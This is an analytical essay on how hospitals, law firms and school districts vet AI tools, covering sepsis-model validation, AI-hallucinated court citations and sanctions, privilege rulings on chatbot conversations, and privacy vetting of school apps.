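Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018. In 2021, an independent evaluation by University of Michigan researchers, covering 38,455 hospitalisations, exposed its faults. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised false alarms for 17% of patients without sepsis, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

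Since only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, these rates imply that about 66 in every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of those patients, missed 44, and raised false alarms for about 159 others. A doctor who receives one of those false alarms learns only that one patient did not have sepsis, and any warning system is sometimes wrong. Only someone with access to the hospital's records could add up the thousands of cases needed to see the overall pattern.

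Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The Michigan test produced 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, published in 2026, combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic's own tests at three sites had produced values between 0.76 and 0.83. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital at the top of that range could reasonably have kept the model and one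 at the bottom should have switched it off, but neither could have learned where it stood from Epic's figures.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six hospitals, and the other three systems contributed one each. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

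| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

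The best evidence for local validation is in the second row of the table. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer of its cases, and nothing on the screen would have warned the staff. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients were sicker and had more complicated conditions. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

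Even these results somewhat overstate the model's performance. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour of care for patients without a blood count, and the study excluded patients whose sepsis began before the model could score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had also already adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study cannot show how it performs at a hospital that installs it as delivered. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

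Local testing could find faults that mattered, but hospitals were slow to act on them. All four health systems used the original model for live alerts until they switched to the new one, between August 2023 and November 2024. One of them was Michigan, whose own researchers had published the poor results in 2021. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Some hospitals may have had good reasons to keep the old version, since a weak alarm might be better than none, and a hospital can change the threshold or add a nurse's check. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

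Hospitals may act on only a small share of faults even when detection is excellent and public, which limits what review is worth. But a test can also do good far beyond the hospital that runs it. According to Wong and colleagues, the new version addressed methodological problems in the first, and hundreds of hospitals now have it, including some that have probably never tested anything. If AI reaches doctors without passing through hospitals, the few expert hospitals can no longer find faults for everyone else, unless the developer gives outside researchers comparable data.

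### Training, feedback and limits on sellers

Hospitals and clinics also affect how well people use a tool. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on an assistant called AI Consult. It ran inside the clinics' record system, read the clinician's notes during a visit, and showed a green, yellow or red signal for the seriousness of any problem it found. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had the assistant with colleagues who did not. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The study found no clear difference in how patients fared. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

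At first, clinicians with AI Consult finished about as many visits with an unresolved red signal as the comparison group, for whom the software ran unseen. They left fewer red signals unresolved only after Penda had experienced colleagues coach them, tracked how each clinician responded to the signals and gave them feedback. The study cannot separate the benefit of the software from that of the coaching, because the same clinicians received both. A doctor who signs up alone gets only the software. A developer could build reminders or training into its product, but would find it harder to supply a respected colleague who asks why a doctor ignored a red signal.

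Restrictions on detailing, in which drug company representatives visit doctors to promote particular drugs, are an older example of hospitals intervening when companies go straight to doctors. Many US academic medical centres have adopted them. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) compared doctors at centres that introduced restrictions with similar doctors elsewhere. After the restrictions began, doctors at those centres prescribed promoted drugs a little less and unpromoted ones a little more. The effect was most consistent at centres that limited representatives' access as well as their gifts and had some way to enforce the rules. The policies were not assigned at random, and a change in prescribing does not necessarily make patients healthier. Still, the study is evidence that an institution can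 weaken a seller's influence on doctors who remain free to prescribe what they like.

OpenEvidence carries drug advertisements, so a company whose representatives are barred from a hospital may still be able to reach its doctors through the app. A policy written for visits and free lunches would not cover this. The hospital could extend the policy to advertising in clinical apps, but it would struggle to enforce this on personal phones. It would have more influence if it were negotiating a contract for the product, because it could then ask for a version without advertisements.

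### Reviewing a general medical chatbot

Some of the checks hospitals developed for predictive models also work for chatbots with little change. Whatever the software does, a hospital can examine the privacy terms, limit who has access, collect reports of errors and make sure it can switch the product off. Most of these checks require control of the accounts, so a hospital cannot apply them to a doctor's personal login.

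A chatbot's accuracy is harder to check than a sepsis model's. A sepsis model gives each patient one score, which reviewers can later compare with the patient's record to see whether sepsis developed. A chatbot answers thousands of different questions in prose, and the record seldom shows whether an answer was right. It also has no alert threshold to adjust and lacks the specific purpose that UC Davis's committee asks about first.

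Healthcare Innovation's *Duke Researchers Offer Frameworks for Evaluating Large-Language Models* describes a Duke study of a narrower generative tool, the software in Epic's system that drafts replies to patients' messages. Researchers compared clinicians' opinions of the drafts with automated scores. The drafts were readable and had a good tone, but some left out things the patient needed to know. A busy doctor could easily miss such an omission because the rest of the reply reads well.

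A hospital could review a general chatbot in a similar way. It could collect questions its doctors have asked, remove identifying details about patients, and have specialists grade the answers. To look for bias, it could change only the patient's sex or race in a question and see whether the advice changes when it should not. Ruling out rare errors would require grading many answers. If graders find no serious errors in *n* answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 answers, that limit is 1%, or up to 100 seriously wrong answers a month in a hospital whose doctors ask 10,000 questions a month.

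A hospital committee is unlikely to grade as many conversations as the 6,924 that OpenAI's physician advisers graded before the launch of ChatGPT for Clinicians. Its advantage is in choosing the questions, because its members know which drugs the pharmacy stocks, which infections on the wards resist which antibiotics, and which specialist is two hours away by road. An answer can agree with every national guideline and still be wrong for that hospital. For general medical knowledge, one large test by the developer or an outside body would probably do more good than hundreds of small ones by hospitals.

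### Reviewing OpenEvidence after doctors had adopted it

The hospitals that integrated OpenEvidence in 2026 were reviewing a product many of their doctors already used. Their known decisions mostly concern access and data, such as hospital logins and Mount Sinai's condition that testing take place before any patient data was used.

These terms are useful, but none of them existed while doctors were using the free app. They do not show whether the answers suit the hospital's patients, and they cannot undo any errors that reached the wards before the hospital tested anything.

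One advantage of late review is that the hospital can find out how doctors already use the tool, whereas a committee considering a new tool has to guess. Once doctors log in through the hospital, and if the contract gives it access to their questions, the hospital can see which ones they ask most often and which fall outside their specialties. It can then send those to its graders first.

The hospital also still controls its patient records. A tool that reads them can make new kinds of mistakes, such as missing an allergy in an old letter or treating a drug the patient has stopped taking as a current prescription. The methods that worked for the sepsis model also apply here. The hospital can run the tool on past patients, whose allergies and prescriptions it can verify, and count the errors before any doctor relies on the results. If the hospital refuses the tool at this stage, its doctors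 go without a new feature but keep the product they already had.

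## What law firms checked

A false citation in a court filing is easier to catch than a wrong answer from a medical chatbot. Anyone can look up a case cited in a brief, and opposing lawyers have good reason to. When AI invents a case, the judge may ask how it got into the brief, and the firm then has to describe the checks that should have stopped it. These explanations show unusually clearly how large firms check their filings, though they come only from firms whose checks failed.

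### Checks that need a firm

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms, described its checks in April 2026, when it apologized to a US bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors in a court filing. Its lawyers can use generative AI only after the firm verifies that they have completed two training modules, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Its office manual tells lawyers to check every AI-generated answer and citation independently before anything goes to a court, regulator or client, as Wilbur reported in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (2026). The firm also has a citation check that applies whether or not anyone used AI.

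Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm, had an AI subcommittee and was piloting a search tool that it had not approved for general use. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm had adopted a policy in July 2025 under which an experienced lawyer had to check that anything AI produced was correct and left nothing out.

Neither firm's account includes much about vendor security or client consent, because the judges were asking about false citations. A large firm has security staff who can find out where a vendor stores documents and whether it trains its models on them. The firm can also negotiate the contract and keep a list of clients who do not want AI used on their files.

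| Check | Large firm | Lawyer who practises alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor security | Security staff can examine the product | Reads the vendor's own description |
| Client confidentiality | Can negotiate terms on storage and training | Chooses among standard accounts |
| Client consent | Can ask clients and record the answers | Can do the same |
| Approved tools | Decides which tools staff may use | Nobody else decides |
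| Training | Can make it a condition of access | Takes courses, but nobody withholds the tool |
| Supervision | A more senior lawyer can review the work | None |
| Citation checking | A junior lawyer or paralegal can check the drafter's work | The drafter checks, or pays someone to |

A solo lawyer can therefore do some version of most of these checks, but not those that need a second person. No one else can withhold the tool until the lawyer has learned its faults, and usually no one else reads the brief.

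A law firm can approve a tool that is unreliable. ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.’s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations* describes a Stanford-led study of AI research products for lawyers, as sold in 2024. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries accurately. Westlaw's product answered 41% to 42% accurately and hallucinated, or gave false information, in about a third of its answers. Both come from established legal publishers, so a firm's committee could easily have approved them. Two courts have since swapped the error rates of Lexis and Westlaw when quoting the study. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit did so in June 2026, and a judge in Washington, D.C. repeated the mistake in September. Checking that the study existed would not have caught the error.

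### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. The hallucinations include invented cases, false quotations from real cases and misleading accounts of what a court decided. Pfefferkorn used the database in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* to find out which US lawyers were responsible.

Pfefferkorn downloaded the data on October 9, 2025 and kept the US cases that involved lawyers or paralegals. Removing a duplicate and two misclassified entries left 114 cases, with court orders dating from June 2023 to October 7, 2025. Pfefferkorn then read the orders, identified the lawyers at fault and looked up the size of their firms. Some solo practices had no website, so Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess their size from a name such as "Law Office of Jane Smith". Several cases involved more than one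 firm, which brought the total to 129 firms and government offices.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101 to 700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Solo and small practices made up 116 of the 129, or 90%. Five lawyers, all working alone or in small firms, appeared in more than one case, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. The lawyers at fault represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy and probate.

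The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT was used in 18 of them, but that count includes versions that firms ran in-house, so it does not show how many lawyers used a personal account. Westlaw's AI tools were used in six cases and LexisNexis's in three, so some lawyers filed errors even though they had used specialist products.

### What the 90% can prove

The figure can't show whether review in larger firms works unless we also know the rate of mistakes per filing. If small practices also produce 90% of all court filings, they make mistakes at the same rate as everyone else.

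Suppose small practices produce a share *b* of all filings, and larger firms and government offices produce the rest. Dividing each group's incidents by its share of filings gives 116/*b* for small practices and 13/(1 − *b*) for the others. The ratio of the two rates is:

(116/13) ÷ (*b*/(1 − *b*))

Pfefferkorn calls the legal profession "dominated by small and solo practices" but does not give their share of lawyers or filings, so the table uses assumed shares. Its last two columns show what happens if one group's errors are half as likely as the other's to reach the database.

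| Assumed share of filings from small practices | Ratio if detection is equal | Ratio if larger firms' errors are half as likely to be detected | Ratio if small practices' errors are half as likely to be detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 4.5 | 17.8 |
| 60% | 5.9 | 3.0 | 11.9 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If small practices produce 80% of filings and incidents are equally likely to be detected in both groups, a filing from a small practice is about 2.2 times as likely to appear in the database as one from a larger firm or government office. The difference disappears if small practices produce 89.9% of filings, or 91.3% if the two government offices are left out. Chance matters more than that exclusion, because larger firms and government offices account for just 13 incidents, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3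 to 4.

Judging small practices by their share of lawyers, rather than their share of filings, would probably make them look worse than they are, because many lawyers in large firms work on deals and seldom file anything in court. But a large firm's brief may cite many more cases than a small firm's, which gives it more chances to include a false one. The ideal figure would be the number of citations that each group checked or failed to check after using AI, but courts cannot collect it.

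Even a reliable ratio of 2 or 3 would not show that review caused the difference. Small practices might use AI more often for research, or lack the money for a good legal database. Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers at such practices were short of time and support long before AI arrived. Some practices with 2 to 25 lawyers may also have had a partner who reviewed everything, which would put reviewed work on both sides of the comparison.

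Court records may undercount large firms' errors. Large firms give a lot of advice that never reaches a judge, and when they do file something false, the two sides may resolve it before the court writes an order. Stephen Glickman, the judge in Washington who repeated the swapped error rates, warned that a real case cited for a point it does not support is more likely to survive a quick check than an invented case, according to ComplexDiscovery. If larger firms have tools or staff that remove the invented cases, the misdescribed ones could remain unnoticed.

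But large firms also tend to face opponents with the time and money to check citations. Those opponents can sometimes recover the cost. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a California case in which the plaintiff's lawyer found faulty citations in a motion. The court awarded fees for some of the work this caused and told the defendant to remove the invented citations without replacing them.

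Opposing lawyers still miss errors. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in one motion to dismiss, then waited to see how opposing counsel would respond. They flagged a single false quotation. If both sides had been small firms with heavy workloads, or the judge had had less time, the motion might never have entered any database.

The database has grown considerably since Pfefferkorn used it. Mukunda (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype* that it had about 90 entries in the spring of 2025. A year later it had 1,334 from around the world, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. More entries would reduce the role of chance but would not solve the detection problem.

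Researchers can avoid that problem by starting from all filings rather than the ones that caused trouble. A Stanford team has examined 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a civil case, from four county courts in California and Oklahoma, according to Brinsa. The team used known hallucination cases to calibrate its method. Brinsa notes, though, that software that detects AI-written text can give reason to doubt who wrote a filing but doesn't show whether the filing describes the law correctly.

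### Three firms with policies

On April 9, 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a company linked to forced labour and fraud in Cambodia. Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner found invented and misquoted authorities in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, the partner in charge, learned of the problem on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026).

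ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports about three dozen errors, while The Global Legal Post reports 42. Some were ordinary human mistakes, such as wrong page references. Dietderich acknowledged that lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy and that the separate citation check had missed both the AI's errors and the human ones. He did not name the AI tool, so it is unclear whether the firm had approved it.

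The citation check is meant to catch the resulting errors when a lawyer ignores the rule to verify everything, and it should work even if the checker doesn't know AI was involved. It did not catch these errors, although anyone who looked up the citations could have found many of them. Above the Law suggests that people edit less strictly when a machine has produced a draft that looks finished. The urgency of an emergency motion may also have contributed.

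A single bad motion reveals little about how often the firm's checks succeed. If a firm files thousands of documents a year and stops 99% of false citations, the public sees only the few it misses. The firm also had enough staff to review all its other filings in the case before Dietderich wrote to the judge. It found more clerical errors but no other errors from AI. A solo lawyer with a full caseload would struggle to do that review in a week.

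The failure at Richards, Layton & Finger more directly involved the people in charge of AI. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading the pilot of the search tool Perplexity Enterprise. Brinsa reports that Rollo used the tool to help draft and condense arguments, assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief in January 2026 without checking the authorities himself. By then, more than 200 employees had completed the firm's AI ethics training.

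Opposing counsel pointed out the false quotations five days later. According to Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Rollo's side filed a corrected brief within a day, but the correction mostly removed quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, the brief still cited a case about the personal use of company money for a general principle about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries, though the case contains no such principle. When the other side objected again, Rollo complained that they should have discussed the matter privately before telling the court.

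The opponents had therefore caught the problem, but the firm then failed to act properly on what they found. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a ruling on a similar case, in which a lawyer received notice that a motion contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer's later filings contained more misstatements of the law and reused one of the fabricated quotations, attributing it to a different case.

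Lori Will, the Delaware judge, ordered both Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. She asked the firm to provide its written AI policies and to explain how it had communicated them to the people involved and what procedures, safeguards and training it had. In August another firm asked to submit further facts about what it called inconsistencies in the account given to the court, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*.

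In November Will fined Rollo $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also records. Brinsa reports that Will treated the firm's policy and training as exceptional circumstances that relieved it of joint responsibility. Firms therefore have a legal reason to adopt such a policy even if it prevents few errors, so having one is weak evidence that anybody follows it.

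In the third case, McCabe, Weisberg & Conway represented a Deutsche Bank company in a foreclosure appeal. The firm told the District of Columbia Court of Appeals that it forbids staff to draft legal documents with AI and reminds them of the ban every year. One of its lawyers still used Google's AI search tool to find cases for the lawyer's first appellate brief, and four of those cases did not exist. The brief listed two other lawyers from the firm, but the firm did not explain what either had done to review it. ComplexDiscovery reports that the firm also never showed the court its policy.

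This was a typical example of shadow AI. Google's tool is free and needs no installation, so the firm's ban worked only if its lawyers obeyed it or somebody checked their work. The opponent, Barry Douglas, had no lawyer, and it was the judges who discovered that the cases were missing. They struck out the brief in September 2026.

Glickman, who was on that panel, wrote separately that the main drafter should check citations, with a trained paralegal as an optional second reader. He thought third and fourth checks by other lawyers would waste money. Similarly, Will ruled that the duty belongs to the lawyer who signs the filing, who cannot pass it to a paralegal or an AI program.

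In either judge's view, the most important check on a citation is to open the cited case and read the relevant passage, which a solo lawyer can do alone. A lawyer who does this for every citation has done more than all three firms did on these briefs. A firm can also add a second reader, who is worth having even if they miss half of the remaining errors.

### People who represent themselves

Pfefferkorn left out another 160 US cases in the same database because the people who filed the false citations had no lawyer. Those cases make up 58% of the total when combined with the 114 involving lawyers. As with small practices, the share means little unless we know how many filings such people make, and judges may read those filings with more suspicion.

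Like lawyers who practise alone, these litigants had no institutional review to lose. Pfefferkorn notes that most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, so for many of these litigants the alternative to a chatbot is a library book or no help at all. The chatbot's mistakes still weaken their cases and waste the time of the other side and the court.

Courts can add a simple check. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, Will (2025) found several incorrect citations in a motion by a man representing himself, warned him, and required him to certify his future filings. Certification makes a litigant stop and think, but someone without legal training or a subscription to a legal database may find it hard to tell whether a real case supports the argument.

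People who can't pay for a lawyer also have less protection against other people's AI errors, because they have no counsel to catch what the other side's law firm misses. Boies Schiller Flexner could check Sullivan & Cromwell's citations line by line, but Douglas, who was contesting a foreclosure, depended on the judges to notice that the bank's cases were invented.

### Consumer chatbots and privilege

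Even an accurate chatbot can damage a case if the other side can read the conversations. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, mainly to keep opponents from seeing a lawyer's thinking. In 2026, US courts began to decide how these protections apply to conversations with AI.

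Bradley Heppner, a company executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation. He later shared the reports with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 documents from his conversations with Claude when they searched his home. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them.

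Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege, and probably all three:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so the conversations were not between a client and a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to decide the question.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy for Claude users allowed it to collect what they typed, train its models on it and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators.
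- Heppner did not use Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer. He acted on his own initiative, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

Rakoff called the last point a closer question, because Heppner said he had always meant to talk to his lawyers. If they had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent, as other skilled professionals who help with a case sometimes do. The work product claim also failed, because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them.

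Heppner had also typed in things his lawyers had told him. Rakoff held that even if that information was privileged at first, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A client who uses a chatbot can therefore undo some of a law firm's work to protect confidentiality without the firm knowing.

Paying for a business account, the lesson often drawn from the ruling, would help with confidentiality if the contract forbade training and disclosure. It would not make Claude a lawyer or mean that a lawyer had directed its use. The table's top left cell is the actual ruling, and the other cells apply Rakoff's reasoning to the remaining combinations.

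| | Client acts alone | Lawyer directs the client |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | Neither protection (Heppner) | Better claim to work product, but privilege doubtful because of the privacy terms |
| Business account with confidentiality terms | Probably neither | Best claim to both |

The bottom right cell matters most to law firms and their corporate clients, and it was still unsettled when Jones Walker, a US law firm, analysed the ruling. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also lists a lawyer's own use of AI among the questions that Rakoff left open. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the ruling's reasoning could reach some business products that let non-lawyer employees ask legal questions. It suggests that companies should have their lawyers oversee any such use.

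Other judges have been more protective. On February 10, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in Detroit ruled on a similar question in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The plaintiff was representing herself and had used AI tools to prepare her civil case. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that she kept work product protection because AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary. The judge did not rule on attorney-client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026). In March a federal court in Colorado was similarly protective of work product in *Morgan v. V2X*, according to Mintz (2026).

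The decisions conflict less than they appear to. Fox Rothschild's *Privilege or Work Product?* explains that a person generally loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, which an AI company usually is not. Privilege is easier to lose, because sharing a privileged conversation with any outsider can waive it. The lack of a lawyer's instructions also doesn't count against someone who has no lawyer. The odd result is that the woman in Detroit who represented herself could keep her AI material private, while Heppner, who had paid for lawyers, could not.

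Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's decision is wrong and threatens the access to legal help that AI can provide. People who cannot afford many hours of a lawyer's time have the most reason to organise their thoughts with a chatbot first, but under Rakoff's approach, doing so could give prosecutors access to their notes.

A solo lawyer who uses a personal account is in a safer position than Heppner was. Fox Rothschild notes that in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California federal court held that prompts written by lawyers were protected work product because they reflected the lawyers' own thinking. But even if a prompt is protected in court, the lawyer may not have been allowed to send a client's documents to an AI company. The duty of confidentiality applies even if no opponent asks to see the conversation.

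A large institution has a better chance of noticing such a breach. Brinsa describes a US Justice Department lawyer who broke department policy by uploading confidential documents to a public AI platform. The documents included two under a court's protective order and employees' personal records, some of them medical. The department's published summary mentions that the lawyer was detected uploading the first document, but not how. A solo lawyer would probably have to notice the same mistake unaided.

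A law firm can't monitor how clients use chatbots at home, however good its own review is. But it can warn clients at the start of a case not to discuss it with a consumer chatbot. If AI would be useful, the firm can give clients written instructions and provide a suitable account. A solo lawyer can give the same warning at no cost.

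## What school districts checked

Unlike most law firm clients, most of the people a school district looks after are children, so an adult has to accept an AI company's terms for them. In the United States, that adult may be a parent, a district official or a teacher with a free account.

Suppose a maths teacher wants to use an AI tutor with a class of 12-year-olds. In a careful district, the technology staff ask the company to sign a student data agreement, which limits what data the company may collect, who else may see it and how long the company may keep it. They check the tutor's minimum age and decide whether parents have to consent. They also adjust the web filter, because schools that receive certain federal funds have to block obscene or harmful material. A specialist tests whether a blind pupil can use the tutor with a screen reader. Curriculum staff compare the tutor's lessons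 with what the state expects pupils to learn that year, and somebody trains the teachers.

An AI tutor can pass privacy checks and still teach fractions badly. Some federal grants require evidence that a product helps pupils learn, but districts can usually buy software without that evidence. The best data on what schools checked is also about privacy, so it shows little about whether anyone tested how well the products teach.

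### FERPA and COPPA

One of the two federal laws that shape the privacy checks is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA). It governs the records of schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*. A school generally needs a parent's consent before it discloses identifiable information from those records, but Venzke counts 16 exceptions in written testimony to a US House committee.

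The most important exception for software lets a school treat an outside company as a "school official". The U.S. Department of Education's *Student Privacy and Online Educational Services* (2014) describes how districts use it to give companies pupils' details without asking each parent. The company must do work that school staff would otherwise do, and the school must keep direct control over how the company uses the records. OpenAI (2025) relies on this exception in its student data agreement, which places the company under the customer's "direct control and supervision".

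FERPA binds schools rather than software companies, and parents cannot sue under it. A student data agreement partly makes up for this by giving the district a contract it can enforce against the company.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to the companies themselves. It covers personal information that online services collect from children under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows that a user is that young. The company must notify parents, get their verifiable consent, and delete a child's information if a parent asks.

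The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) expands the definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers such as fingerprints. According to the FTC's summary, companies also need separate parental consent before sharing a child's information with others for advertising or similar purposes, and they cannot keep that information indefinitely.

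The amendments left out the change that would have mattered most to districts. FTC guidance has long allowed a school to consent in place of parents when a product serves an educational purpose. The agency had proposed writing this into the rule and requiring contracts between schools and companies, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The FTC dropped the proposal to avoid conflict with the Department of Education's planned changes to FERPA. In July 2026 the department still planned to propose those changes, including new terms for disclosures to vendors, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026).

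Schools therefore still rely on the FTC's guidance. It advises the school or district to judge a product's privacy practices "rather than delegating that decision to the teacher". A school also can't consent on parents' behalf if the company will use the data for unrelated commercial purposes.

Neither law does much to protect a 14-year-old who opens a chatbot account at home. The pupil is too old for COPPA, and FERPA does not apply because the school has disclosed nothing.

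### How many apps schools vetted

Internet Safety Labs, a US non-profit that tests software, searched the websites of 663 schools, 13 from each state and the District of Columbia, for the technology they required or recommended for pupils. *2022 K12 Edtech Safety Benchmark Findings Report 2* (LeVasseur and Doern, 2023) reports that 29% of the schools showed signs that all of this technology had been screened for privacy. About 45% published a list of the technology, and 14% gave parents a way to consent or opt out.

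The researchers did not check their findings with the schools. They would have counted a school as doing no vetting if it screened products without mentioning it online, or if it screened only the products it paid for. The true share of schools that did some vetting is therefore probably higher than 29%.

Schools had no contract for most of the products. Internet Safety Labs' *2022 K-12 Edtech Benchmark Revisited* (2025) reports an average of 19 apps per school, of which the school licensed about five. Pupils downloaded the other 14 or signed up for them on their own. Schools were thus sending children to direct-to-consumer products before chatbots became common.

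Some districts kept much longer lists. The 153 schools whose lists marked products as approved had approved an average of 214 products each. Approval often meant only that the product had a privacy policy. Norfolk Public Schools in Virginia had consented under COPPA to 754 apps and websites on pupils' behalf, including those of ABC News and the doll maker American Girl. One person spending half an hour on each privacy policy would need more than nine working weeks to read that many.

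These lists show what schools recommended but don't show what people used. A pupil may ignore most of an approved list and spend every evening on a product that isn't on it. To measure how far use differed from the list, a district would have to compare the list with network records, which would still miss phones and home computers.

Schools serving low-income families appeared to do the least vetting. None of the sampled schools where most families earned between $20,000 and $39,000 had systematic vetting, according to Internet Safety Labs' *Privacy Inequity in EdTech* (2024). Education Week's *A New Digital Divide?* (2024) notes that this group included only 18 schools. Still, if 29% of schools vetted at every income level, the chance of finding none among 18 would be about 0.2%. As with independent hospitals, there may have been no check for a teacher at one of these schools to skip by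 adopting a tool alone.

### Whether vetted apps shared less data

Internet Safety Labs also tested 1,357 of the apps. It recorded what data each app sent and which outside companies' code it contained. It gave 78% of the apps its worst rating, "Do Not Use". LeVasseur and Doern then compared the apps at schools with and without vetting.

| | No vetting found | Vetting found |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 473 | 190 |
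| Average number of apps | 18.5 | 23.6 |
| Apps rated "Do Not Use" | 58% | 58% |
| Apps rated "High Risk" | 23% | 23% |
| Schools with ads in their apps | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| Schools with retargeting ads in their apps | 7.0% | 2.1% |

Vetting made no difference to the apps' ratings. Because schools that vetted also recommended more apps, their pupils may have encountered more of the badly rated ones. LeVasseur and Doern suggest that vetting may give schools false confidence.

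Schools that vetted were less likely to have retargeting ads, which follow a user from one site or app to another. Four of the 190 had them, compared with 33 of the 473 others. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though the smaller difference in ads generally could be.

The pattern was similar among apps whose makers had signed student data agreements through the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network that supplies districts with standard contracts. Internet Safety Labs' *2022 US K12 EdTech Product Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports ads in 8.0% of these apps, compared with 18.6% of apps with no agreement, privacy pledge or certification. For retargeting ads, the figures were 2.3% and 12.1%. But among the apps that the researchers could rate, about 75% in each group received the worst rating. The agreements may have reduced advertising, or companies that did not depend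 on advertising may have been more willing to sign them.

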